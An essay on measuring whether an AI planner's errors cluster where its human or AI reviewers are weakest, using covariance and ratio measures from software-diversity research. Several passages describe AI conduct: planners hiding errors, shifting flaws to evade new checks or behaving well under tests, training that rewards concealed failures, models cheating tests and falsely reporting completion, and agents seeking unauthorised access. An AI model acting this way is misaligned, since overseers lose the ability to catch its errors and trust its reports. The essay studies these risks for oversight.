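# Measuring whether an AI planner's errors cluster in its reviewers' blind spots

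## Planners, reviewers and the errors that pass review

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes plans for others to approve and carry out, such as a staffing rota for a hospital or a sequence of changes to a company's servers. The people or AI models that decide whether a plan goes ahead are the planner's reviewers, and like all reviewers they miss some mistakes. How much harm gets past them depends on how often the planner makes mistakes and on whether those mistakes are the kinds the reviewers tend to miss. If two planners make the same number of mistakes, one can still do twice as much damage as the other because its reviewers miss more of them. Counting a planner's mistakes is hard, and finding out which kinds get past review is harder because nobody noticed the mistakes that matter most.

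One reason to split work between a planner, its reviewers and whoever acts on the approved plan is safety. In Drexler's "open agency model", a general picture of advanced AI, some models propose many plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. A single large model could in principle fill all of these roles. Drexler expects AI that only roughly does what people intend to be less dangerous when the roles are separated than when one opaque agent plans and acts by itself. That seems right, but the separation protects only against errors that the critics can see.

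Parts of computer operations already work this way. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that help run networks and servers, including some that are allowed to draft a change but not to apply it. It finds the evidence for these systems comparatively strong for reading and diagnosis, and much less complete for changing a live configuration. In a design from PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026), one AI model drafts a change to a live database, and a second reviews the draft and the results of rehearsing it on a copy. An ordinary deterministic program, the only part with write access, then applies what the reviewer approved.

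### Errors, misses and false alarms

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database to new servers by Monday. A planner drafts a dozen steps, including copying the data, keeping the copy in sync with the original, switching the applications over on Saturday night, deleting unused indexes, and keeping the old machines for a week in case the company has to go back. Two engineers read the draft and approve or reject it. A script runs whatever they approve.

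An error is a flaw that makes the plan fail its stated purpose or cause harm, whatever produced the flaw. If a migration plan switches the applications over before the last orders have reached the new servers, those orders are lost, so the plan contains an error. Clumsy wording is not an error. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written plans for writing tasks. They sorted plan errors into missing steps, irrelevant steps, incorrect steps and steps in the wrong order. A migration plan can contain any of these.

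It is not always clear whether a plan contains an error. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) asked 248 people whether they trusted an AI assistant's plans for everyday jobs such as paying a credit card bill. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model. The researchers had rated the credit card plan as imperfect, so they scored trust in it as a mistake. Yet when software ran that plan without human help, the outcome was correct 78% of the time. Anyone measuring how many errors reviewers miss has to decide beforehand whether a plan like that contains one.

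An index lets a database find rows without reading a whole table, and the database counts how often queries use each one. In the step about unused indexes, the planner finds a count of zero on the main server and proposes to delete the index. But each server keeps its own count, and a replica (a second server with a copy of the data, used for running reports, for example) may depend on that index all day. In tests by PostgresAI, one model deleted indexes that looked unused on the main server and crippled a replica. The engineers in the example check the step carefully, but they look at the same statistics on the same server, find the same zero and approve. The plan now contains an undetected error, meaning an error in a plan that the reviewers approved. If these engineers would usually miss errors of this kind, then this kind of error is one of their blind spots.

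Different reviewers have different blind spots. An engineer who once spent a weekend dealing with a deleted index would check the replica first. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one with a single flaw, and recorded how often the judge scored the flawed note lower. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 79–94% when the flaw was something added or altered and 50–63% when it was a missing fact; chance would give 50%. In a separate study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. So omissions in clinical notes look like a blind spot of AI judges, and perhaps not of doctors. An omission leaves no text to object to, so a migration plan that leaves out the nightly billing job can look as complete as one that includes it.

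Detectability is the probability that the reviewers would catch a given kind of error. It depends on what they can check as well as on their skill. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts about companies against the companies' financial statements, and each lookup showed it one line. It caught about a third of the planted defects when it had one lookup and all of them when it had nine. Likewise, the two engineers usually miss the index error, but with access to the replica's statistics they might usually catch it, even if they were no more skilled.

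The miss rate is the share of a set of errors that reviewers fail to catch. For errors of a single kind, it is one minus detectability, so if reviewers catch such an error with probability 0.9, their miss rate on it is 10%. For a mixed set, it also depends on how common each kind of error is, so the same reviewers can have a low miss rate with one planner and a high one with another.

Miss rates can be very high. One plan in the study by He and colleagues put two currency trades into a single step, although the software could perform only one action per step. The plan failed every time the software ran it as written. Among participants who could not edit the plan, 80–89% said they trusted it, depending on the group. These participants were crowd workers, not engineers, and saying that one trusts a plan is a weaker commitment than signing it off. Still, the error resembles the index error,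 because the plan made sense as English but failed because of how the software worked.

A false alarm is a sound plan that reviewers reject as flawed. In the same two groups, 3–19% distrusted sound plans. Ghosh and colleagues scored misses and false alarms separately, which is necessary because a reviewer who rejected every plan would have no misses but would also reject every sound plan. In PostgresAI's tests, one AI reviewer, Claude Haiku 5.5, blocked almost every change once it had noisy rehearsal data, while another, GLM 5.3, approved a dangerous change after it passed a quick test on a small table. The company's full arrangement did better, stopping 12 of 13 harmful changes and approving 377 of 378 that were safe or unclassified. But this was a replay of past changes on the company's own benchmark, and 13 harmful changes are too few to estimate a miss rate precisely.

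### Two planners with the same error rate

Suppose the company now uses a planner for all its operations work. 80% of the tasks are checkable, and reviewers mi 10% of the errors in them. The other 20% are hard to check, and reviewers miss 70% of the errors in those. Some tasks are hard to check because they call for judgement. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "hard-to-supervise" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Others are hard to check for practical reasons, such as when the evidence is on a server that nobody opened.

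The percentages are invented, and real ones may be much worse. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested how many of human reviewers' concerns about coding agents' instruction files three AI reviewers would also find. The AI reviewers found 5–7% of the concerns that can be checked against facts. The best of the three found 2.2% of the concerns about whether an instruction should exist at all.

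Planner A errs on 10% of the tasks of both kinds. Planner B errs on 5% of the checkable tasks and 30% of the hard ones, which also comes to 10% overall (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%). Assume that each task gets one plan, that no plan has more than one error, and that the reviewers raise no false alarms. Over 1,000 tasks:

| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 800 checkable tasks | 80 (72 caught, 8 missed) | 40 (36 caught, 4 missed) |
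| Errors on the 200 hard tasks | 20 (6 caught, 14 missed) | 60 (18 caught, 42 missed) |
| Plans with a caught error | 78 (7.8%) | 54 (5.4%) |
| Plans with an undetected error | 22 (2.2%) | 46 (4.6%) |
| Plans approved | 922 | 946 |
| Share of approved plans with an error | about 2.4% | about 4.9% |

B does better than A in review, even though more of its approved plans contain errors. The engineers find errors in 5.4% of B's plans and 7.8% of A's. They approve plans with undetected errors in 4.6% of all cases for B and 2.2% for A. Among approved plans, the only ones people downstream receive, the error rates are about 4.9% for B and 2.4% for A. The reviewers are equally skilled in both cases, but they miss 46% of B's errors and 22% of A's because most of B's errors fall in their blind spots, where they are least likely to notice them.

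The overall error rate doesn't distinguish the two either, since it is 10% for both. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) makes the same point about diagnosis. Of two models with 90% accuracy, one may fail on the same cases as clinicians, while the other gets those cases right.

A fall in rejections can also overstate how much a planner has improved. Suppose B's developers remove all of its errors on checkable tasks. Rejections fall by two thirds, from 54 to 18 per 1,000, but undetected errors fall only from 46 to 42.

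False alarms would not change the comparison much. If the reviewers also rejected 5% of sound plans, each planner would lose another 45 plans, but the 22 and 46 undetected errors would still pass review.

The company carries out 46 flawed plans per 1,000, whatever the reason B's errors pass review. B may be hiding its errors from the engineers. It may simply be worse at tasks that are hard for everybody; Amoei and colleagues point to screening mammograms, where the lesions that radiologists find difficult are difficult for AI too. Or B's training may have rewarded plans that reviewers approved, which discourages the errors reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue, without presenting measurements, that such pressure will concentrate the mistakes of AI research agents among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch,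 even if the agents are not scheming.

### What the caught errors leave open

The engineers know only about the errors they caught. Counting these ranks the planners in the wrong order, but sorting them by type of task might help. The engineers caught 72 of A's errors on checkable tasks and 6 on hard ones, compared with 36 and 18 for B, so a careful reader would at least notice that B has trouble with hard tasks.

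That is a useful hint, but it doesn't settle which planner is safer. If the reviewers missed only 10% of errors on every task, including the hard ones, A's 78 caught errors would come with about 9 undetected ones and B's 54 with 6, so B would be the better planner. The record of caught errors would be the same as in the case where B lets through twice as many errors as A. The two cases differ in the miss rate on hard tasks, which can't be learned from the rejected plans. Sorting also requires someone to know already which tasks are hard to check, and the engineers who looked up the index didn't know they were on the wrong server.

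The errors that reviewers catch are not a fair sample of the errors that matter. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, the people who wrote the instruction files acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, but only 55% of those that the AI reviewers caught.

The company therefore has to look outside its ordinary review to learn how often its reviewers miss each kind of error, and how often the planner makes the kinds they tend to miss. It can measure the first by slipping known flaws into plans. The second requires tasks with known answers, or a more thorough judge who rechecks approved plans. Waiting for damage is a poor substitute, because although a crippled replica is noticed within hours, nobody may ever trace a few hundred customers' wrong bills back to the plan. Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to do a version of this before adopting a diagnostic model, by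 scoring the unaided clinician and the model separately on the same cases against a reference standard. As far as they know, nobody has yet published such a breakdown for a hospital's own cases.

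## Why measure clustering instead of intent

Someone at the company who sees that planner B made 46 undetected errors in 1,000 tasks will probably ask whether B is hiding its mistakes. The answer matters a great deal for some purposes, but the company can learn most of what it needs to know about its losses without it, by measuring how far B's errors cluster in the engineers' blind spots. Errors cluster when reviewers miss the planner's errors more often than they miss a comparison set of errors.

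### The argument for setting intent aside

B's total of 46 undetected errors comes from multiplying the number of errors it made of each kind by the rate at which the engineers miss that kind, then adding the results. This total doesn't depend on why B made the errors. A missing billing job does the same harm whether B left it out to escape notice or because billing jobs were rare in its training data.

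An engineer who looks only at the plans and the verdicts cannot tell from the pattern whether B's errors come from deceit, training or the difficulty of the task.

Intent is also hard to observe, partly because researchers disagree about what to look for. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, call behaviour "deceptive" if it makes work look better to a human judge than it is, and note that other researchers also require an intention. Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. To apply that definition to B, an evaluator would have to identify B's objective and show that leaving out the billing job served it. The reasoning that many models write out before they act might help, but it is becoming a less reliable guide. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties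 that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

Errors are easier to observe than intent. The company can check whether a plan deletes an index that a replica uses, and the review log records whether the engineers approved the plan. So the company can directly estimate how much the errors cluster in the engineers' blind spots. It can often act on the result too, because engineers who can see the replica's statistics will catch more of these errors, whatever caused them.

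*Measure what the machine does not what it means*, a forum post about military AI, makes a broader version of this case. It recommends testing systems repeatedly on tasks like those they will face, and treating accounts of a model's reasons as hypotheses. It also expresses doubt that words like "intention" and "deception" fit language models at all. The case for measuring clustering doesn't depend on that point, because the sum would still be 46 even if B had intentions in the full human sense.

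### How errors cluster without intent

Some tasks are hard for the planner and the reviewers alike. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reformatting text. It rated each question's difficulty by how often people expected an average person to fail it. The harder the question, the less often the models got it right. Other participants who checked the models' answers often accepted wrong ones, including on questions they could recognise as hard. The models are old and most of the participants were not experts, so the numbers don't carry over to current planners and professional engineers, but the same tasks may also be hard for both of them.

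However, some tasks that are hard to do are easy to check. Finding the word hidden in "elmtweoascnednkg" takes most people a long time, but anyone can confirm that "acknowledgements" has the same letters. Zhou and colleagues found that anagrams were one of the few areas where people seldom accepted wrong answers, even well beyond the easiest anagrams. A hospital rota is similar in that it is hard to draw up, but a double booking is easy to spot. Shared difficulty produces clustering only where making a plan and checking it get harder together.

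People may be strongest where the AI is weakest. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) studied a workflow for AI-assisted social science in which a human checkpoint could stop weak analyses. Reliability improved most on a historical dataset with unusual conventions and little published literature, where one would expect a language model to struggle most. The gain came from the whole workflow, and the study didn't measure how often reviewers missed errors, so this is weak evidence against clustering, but it is a reason to measure clustering rather than assume it.

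Training can produce clustering even on tasks of equal difficulty, because it removes the errors that reviewers notice. Suppose planner A makes 80 errors on checkable tasks and 20 on hard ones, and each round of training cuts each kind of error by half the rate at which reviewers catch it. Reviewers catch 90% of the errors on checkable tasks, so these fall by 45% a round. They catch 30% of the errors on hard tasks, so these fall by 15%. After five rounds, A makes about 4 errors on checkable tasks and 9 on hard ones. Reviewers now catch about 6 errors instead of 78 and miss about 7 instead of 22, so their miss rate has risen from 22% to 51%.

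A is much safer after this training, but its remaining errors are much harder to catch. Someone who looked only at the miss rate would think A had become more dangerous.

In that example, training only removes errors, some faster than others, but it can also reward new ones. Lang and colleagues analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare samples of a model's work and training pushes the model towards what they prefer. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can send error messages where the user won't see them. A user who sees no error message can't tell whether the assistant left the system alone or hid a failed installation. If the user assumes nothing failed, training rewards the assistant for hiding failures.

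The general result rests on a piece of bookkeeping. For any way of behaving, averaged over many tasks:

apparent value = true value + overestimates − underestimates

Apparent value here means what the work seems to be worth to a person who sees only part of it. Given unlimited comparisons, and some simplifying assumptions about how people choose, this kind of training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value. If that behaviour is truly worse than the best one available, people must overestimate it more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call larger overestimates "deceptive inflation" and smaller underestimates "overjustification", where the AI gives up some real value to make a good impression. Only inflation resembles an undetected error. A planner that overjustifies by padding every plan with needless charts wastes time, but its reviewers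 haven't missed a flaw that will lose orders.

This derivation doesn't depend on the assistant's aims. It depends on the person judging without knowing how the assistant tends to behave. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the assistant hid failures would discount its silence correctly, so apparent and true value would agree on average. Real reviewers are somewhere between these two cases, and the theorem doesn't give the size of the effect for them, so measuring it requires experiments.

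The planner and its reviewers may also have learned the same wrong assumption from the same texts. If the engineers' tutorials and the planner's training data both recommend deleting any index with a count of zero, the planner will propose it and the engineers will see nothing odd. The evidence for this kind of shared error is better between AI models than between models and people. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, models from different families scored close to the maximum but gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. Overlapping training data would explain that, although the study couldn't establish the cause. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. Engineers read some of the same manuals, but they have also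 dealt with failures that no manual mentions.

A reading habit can have the same effect as a shared belief. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating fluent, well-organised AI answers had trouble seeing logical contradictions and subtle biases, and tended to fill in gaps themselves. Both models and evaluators relied on keywords or skimming instead of checking the analysis. Such a reader might approve a migration plan with a step headed "Verify backups" even if the step only confirms that the backup files exist.

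Sometimes a planner and its reviewers share a bad source, like the server whose statistics misled both the planner and the engineers. *Measure what the machine does not what it means* discusses a possible case, a US strike that destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran. According to the post, a preliminary military investigation found that the strike relied on outdated intelligence, and human analysts, lawyers and commanders had all signed off on the target. The US military has confirmed that it used AI tools to process intelligence in the campaign. That doesn't establish what AI contributed to choosing this target, but an AI system and its overseers would fail together in this way if they worked from the same outdated records.

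Reviewers can also miss an error because it would never have occurred to them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that writes a test of whether another AI is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which lets the model under test recognize what is going on. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, and a reviewer who reads the code carefully may not think about the file name. Some of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested could add 50-digit numbers but failed to add 3913 and 92, the kind of easy sum a busy reviewer is least likely to check. But a bizarre step can also stand out because no colleague would have written it. Evaluators therefore need to measure how often each group of reviewers misses unfamiliar errors.

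### Whether AI errors are harder to spot than human ones

Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest case that an AI's errors will cluster in its reviewers' blind spots. They write about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend and which AI agents increasingly do themselves. Two of their five reasons are that agents are trained on human approval and make mistakes unlike human ones. Bowkis and colleagues also expect agents to use arguments that people can't follow, to produce more work than people can review with care, and to produce results that go wrong together because the agents share weights and training data.

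These last two reasons are important, but they aren't quite about clustering. A heavy workload makes reviewers miss more of everything, so it need not change how their miss rate on AI errors compares with their miss rate on human errors in the same workload. Ten reassuring studies that share one doubtful assumption may each be sound within its limits, but it is a mistake to count them as ten independent pieces of evidence. A company could make the same mistake by approving a dozen changes separately when all of them rely on the same untested backup.

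The paper's evidence does not fully support its argument. Its most concrete figures concern two models from earlier in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These rates are high and the errors are worrying, but the developers' own tests caught them. Showing that errors concentrate where reviewers are weakest would require giving the same reviewers AI errors and human errors and comparing the miss rates, which the paper does not do. Bowkis and colleagues also describe many current errors as relatively easy to catch, and their prediction is about harder tasks and further training.

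The setting also differs. They stress that alignment research lacks safe feedback, because a mistaken safety assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anyone discovers the mistake. A company running databases gets that feedback when a replica is crippled, though perhaps not when bills are wrong.

Part of the worry follows from the fact that people make systematic errors, without any prediction about AI. Suppose the engineers misjudge 2% of the plans that colleagues ordinarily send them, and nobody knows which 2%. An AI planner sends a different mix of plans. If no kind of plan is more than five times as common in the planner's mix as in the ordinary one, the engineers will misjudge at most 10% of the planner's plans. If some kinds are fifty times as common, the limit rises to 100%, so the 2% figure guarantees nothing. The engineers' good record on human colleagues' plans therefore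 can't replace measuring how well they judge the planner's.

Repeating a review also doesn't remove systematic errors. An engineer who overlooks a step because they are tired may catch it on a second reading, but one who reads the wrong server's statistics will see the same zero every time. Debate, a proposed oversight method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, has the same problem. A judge may be right about nearly all ordinary questions and still be wrong about many of those the debaters raise, because trained debaters will steer towards questions that help them win.

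### What a deceiver would change

Intent has made no difference so far because the sum counts errors that have already happened, but it can make a large difference to later errors. Suppose that half of B's 60 errors on hard tasks delete indexes that a replica needs, half leave out a necessary job, and the engineers miss 70% of each. The company then gives the engineers the replica's statistics, which cuts their miss rate on index errors to 10%. If B keeps making the same mistakes, undetected errors fall from 46 to 28. If B is hiding its mistakes and can tell that the engineers now check replicas, it can make all 60 errors by leaving out necessary jobs, and undetected errors stay at 46.

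Measuring again whenever the reviewers change would reveal the shift in the planner's errors, but it wouldn't prove deceit, because a planner retrained on the engineers' new verdicts could drift the same way. An ordinary planner's habits drift mainly when the developers retrain it or its work changes, and the company can schedule new measurements around those dates. A deceptive planner, however, can change its errors whenever it notices an opportunity, including the day after the second measurement. Changing reviewers unannounced helps, to the extent that the planner can't detect the change.

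A deceiver might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. Tests that look like ordinary work make this harder, and so does having a more thorough judge recheck some real plans after approval, since the planner can't know which ones the judge will pick. Neither measure helps much if the flaws are rare. If a planner hides one serious flaw in every 10,000 plans, a recheck of 300 plans chosen at random has about a 3% chance of including a flawed plan. The judge also has blind spots, and a capable deceiver could hide flaws in them.

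*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's internal agents worked for days to get unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI itself and to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such persistence makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a planner would hide flaws from its reviewers, though it doesn't show that planners are doing so.

A saboteur could also choose a flaw that destroys the backups, while accidental mistakes will range from trivial to serious. The company can correct the count by weighting each error by the harm it would do, but only if the sample includes the serious errors. To guard against a disaster that isn't in the sample, the company has to limit what any single approved plan can do, for example by keeping one backup that the planner's changes can't reach.

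The remaining objection is that intent matters for trust and blame. If the company learned that B had deliberately hidden one error, it would have reason to distrust B on payroll and hiring as well as on databases. A measured miss rate for database plans would not give it that reason. Intent often matters in law too. Just Security, a law and policy publication, explains that criminal punishment is mostly for people who have deliberately done something prohibited.

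*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) points out that if liability requires an intention, and AI agents don't have intentions as people do, harm done through AI might escape liability. It proposes objective standards, which don't depend on the AI's state of mind. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) sets out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. A measurement of clustering fits more easily with objective standards, because it can show what an operator knew, or could have found out, about the errors its reviewers were missing.

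*Measure what the machine does not what it means* answers the worry about blame by comparison with a naval officer who authorises a missile strike. The officer need not understand the guidance algorithm, but must know the missile's performance and failure modes, and is responsible for the decision to use it. The comparison is a good answer to who is responsible, but a weaker one to whether the planner can be trusted, because a deceptive planner, unlike a missile, might fail differently depending on who inspects it. A company with good evidence that its planner deceives reviewers should put less weight on its earlier measurements of the planner, and should hesitate to give it any work on which the company has never measured its errors.

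## Choosing the quantity to estimate

The engineers miss planner B's errors about twice as often as planner A's, but that ratio is only one way to measure clustering. Some alternatives fall whenever a planner makes fewer errors, wherever those errors lie, and the ratio itself can rise when review improves. An evaluator has to pick a measure before collecting data and decide which errors to compare the planner's errors with, and the second choice usually matters more.

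### The covariance formula

Let x stand for a case, which for now means a task. Let e(x) be the chance that the planner errs on x, and m(x) the chance that the reviewers would miss an error there. Assume that, for any given x, whether the planner errs has no bearing on whether the reviewers would miss the error. The chance of an undetected error on x is then e(x) × m(x). Averaging over all the tasks the planner receives, and writing E for the average, gives

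P(undetected error) = E[e × m] = E[e] × E[m] + Cov(e, m)

The last step uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. The covariance is positive when the planner tends to err more on tasks where reviewers miss more errors, and negative when it tends to err more on tasks where they miss fewer.

Both planners err on 10% of tasks, and the engineers would miss 22% of errors spread evenly over the tasks (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 70%). Planner A errs equally often everywhere, so its covariance is zero and its undetected errors come to 0.10 × 0.22 = 0.022 per task. For planner B, the average product of error rate and miss rate is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.046 undetected errors per task. Its covariance is 0.046 − 0.022 = 0.024, slightly more than half of its undetected errors.

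The miss rate on the planner's own errors is E[e × m] / E[e]. If the reference errors are spread evenly over the tasks, the miss rate on those is E[m]. Dividing one by the other gives

clustering ratio = E[e × m] / (E[e] × E[m]) = 1 + Cov(e, m) / (E[e] × E[m])

For B this is 1 + 0.024/0.022, or about 2.1.

The independence assumption fails when something that x leaves out affects both the planner and the reviewers. Suppose some of the 200 hard tasks come with an out-of-date network diagram, and B and the engineers both rely on it. B may still err on 30% of the hard tasks, and the engineers may still be prone to miss errors on 70% of them, but B's errors now tend to fall on the tasks where the engineers would miss them. In the worst case the engineers miss all 60 of B's errors on hard tasks instead of 42. They would miss fewer than 42 if B expressed doubt about the steps it is most likely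 to get wrong and they checked those steps more carefully. A deceptive planner that errs only when a careless reviewer is on duty would also break the assumption. An evaluator can avoid the problem by measuring the miss rate directly on the planner's own errors, which already include any such overlap, but not by estimating m(x) from planted errors.

### Where the formula comes from

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote. If two versions each failed once in a thousand times, and did so independently, they would fail together once in a million. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate teams don't guarantee this. Let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For two programs picked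 separately at random,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each come up tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time overall, but both do so 26% of the time instead of the 25% that independence would give. Even a small excess like this matters for software that must hardly ever fail. In one of their numerical examples, each version fails on 1 input in 5,000 and the target is less than one failure in a billion. Five voting versions would be enough if failures were independent, but with the spread of difficulty they assumed, it takes seventeen.

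In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) give the chance that the second program fails when the first has failed as E[θ] + Var(θ)/E[θ]. Dividing this by E[θ] gives the clustering ratio for the special case in which e and m are the same function. In their toy example with five possible inputs, one program fails with probability 0.0058 and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about 110 times the probability if failures were independent. They also describe how John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, but groups of three that voted were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions.

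*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) gives a more general model, which fits a planner and its reviewers better because it doesn't assume that both versions come from the same pool of programmers. It allows the two versions to come from different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. The variance then becomes a covariance, as in the formula for e and m. This covariance can be negative, because one team may find easy what the other finds hard. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in data from another experiment, though the 2001 review calls the negative case rather contrived.

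Plan review is more like checking than voting, and in checking the sign of the covariance can change from one set of errors to another. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) uses an experiment in which computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two railway signalling programs, some by reading the code and others by testing it. The covariance between the two groups' miss rates was +0.004 for one program and −0.038 for the other, or about 1.02 and 0.82 as ratios. With only eight faults in each program, a few of them can decide the sign.

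Negative covariance can also occur between people and language models. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, compared programs by 14 language models with old human solutions to three programming puzzles. The models' programs tended to fail together, as human programs do. But in some groups, a human program and a model's program failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one puzzle, for each of 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases, about 43% of the human programs failed but only about 2.5% of the commercial models' programs did. On another, the models did much worse than people, perhaps because of output formatting. These are small puzzles, and a reviewer reads a plan instead of writing a rival one, but the result is still a good reason not to assume that the covariance is positive.

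### Readers with a computer aid

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, applied this mathematics to people who work with a machine. A reader examines breast X-rays for signs of cancer, and a program marks features worth a closer look. Among patients who do have cancer, if the reader searches the films alone before looking at the marks, a feature escapes notice only when both miss it:

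P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance of the two across cases

This requires the reader's search to be unaffected by the program, and Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers would keep to such a procedure. Someone who sees the marks along with the film may pay less attention to the unmarked parts. Their second model therefore gives the reader one chance of failure when the program has marked the right features and another when it hasn't. They illustrated it with numbers of realistic size, which do not describe a real product:

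| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary use | 90% | 10% |
| Program misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the program succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the program misses | 18% | 90% |

Overall, the reader fails to call back 18.9% of the patients with cancer. If the program's developers cut its misses on easy cases to a tenth of their current number, this rate falls only to 18.7%, even though nine cancers in ten are easy cases. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. When the program misses an easy case, the reader's chance of failure rises by only 4 percentage points, because the reader usually finds the cancer anyway. When the program misses a difficult case, the reader's chance of failure rises by 50 percentage points.

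If t(x) is that rise, the reader's overall failure rate is

E[failure when the program succeeds] + E[program misses] × E[t] + Cov(program misses, t)

With the numbers in the table, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189. The first term would remain even with a perfect program. The program's misses add the other two terms, the larger of which, 0.014, is the covariance.

Planner B's developers face much the same choice, since nearly all of its undetected errors are on hard tasks. The model also shows why m(x) may change over time. Strigini and colleagues expected that readers might grow complacent as they came to rely on the program, or learn to spot its failures. Engineers who have approved three hundred good plans in a row may read the next one less carefully, so a miss rate measured in the planner's first month could be out of date by its sixth.

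### Which measure for which question

The table gives five measures for planners A and B, and for a version of B that makes a tenth as many errors on every kind of task. The reference errors are spread evenly over the tasks.

| | Planner A | Planner B | B with a tenth of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors per 1,000 tasks | 22 | 46 | 4.6 |
| Covariance | 0 | 0.024 | 0.0024 |
| Clustering ratio | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
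| Phi | 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Covariance is the right measure of how much damage the clustering does. B's covariance means 24 more undetected errors per 1,000 tasks than if its errors were spread evenly. Covariance falls in proportion as the planner makes fewer errors, so it is suitable for measuring damage but not where the errors lie.

The clustering ratio shows whether reviewers are worse at catching this planner's errors than other errors. It doesn't change if the planner's errors of every kind fall by the same proportion. However, its maximum depends on how many of the reference errors the reviewers miss. Reviewers can't miss more than 100% of the planner's errors, so the ratio can't exceed about 4.5 for engineers who miss 22% of the reference errors, or 1.25 for reviewers who miss 80%. Two teams with the same ratio may therefore differ greatly in how close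 they are to missing all of the planner's errors.

Better review can also raise the ratio. Suppose a new tool cuts the engineers' miss rate on checkable tasks from 10% to 1% but leaves their miss rate on hard tasks unchanged. B's undetected errors fall from 46 to about 42 per 1,000, but its ratio rises from 2.1 to 2.9, because the engineers have improved mostly on errors that B seldom makes. Almeida and colleagues warn about a different ratio, the failure rate of a single program divided by that of a pair. This ratio exceeded 2.9 million when they paired human programs with those of small open-weight models, but they called the figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

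Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no facts about each task, whether the planner errs and whether the reviewers would miss an error there:

phi = Cov(e, m) / √(E[e] × (1 − E[e]) × E[m] × (1 − E[m]))

The phi coefficient measures how well planner errors and reviewer misses predict each other, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its value also depends on the base rates, meaning how often the planner errs and how often the reviewers miss errors. If B's error rate falls from 10% of tasks to 1%, phi drops from 0.19 to 0.06, although the engineers still miss 46% of the remaining errors. A developer who reports a falling phi may therefore simply have a planner that errs less. The base rates also limit how high phi can go. B errs on 10% of tasks and the engineers would miss errors on 22%, so phi would be only 0.63 even if they missed every one of B's errors. CAPA, which Goel and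 colleagues use to compare the mistakes of two AI models, adjusts for accuracy in a different way.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023), in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, mention phi among several measures for pairs of image classifiers. Another is disagreement, the share of cases that exactly one of the two classifiers gets right. Among the 364 three-model groups they tested, those with more disagreement tended to gain less over their best member. A poor model often disagrees with good ones, so disagreement is a bad substitute for measuring which errors get past the reviewers.

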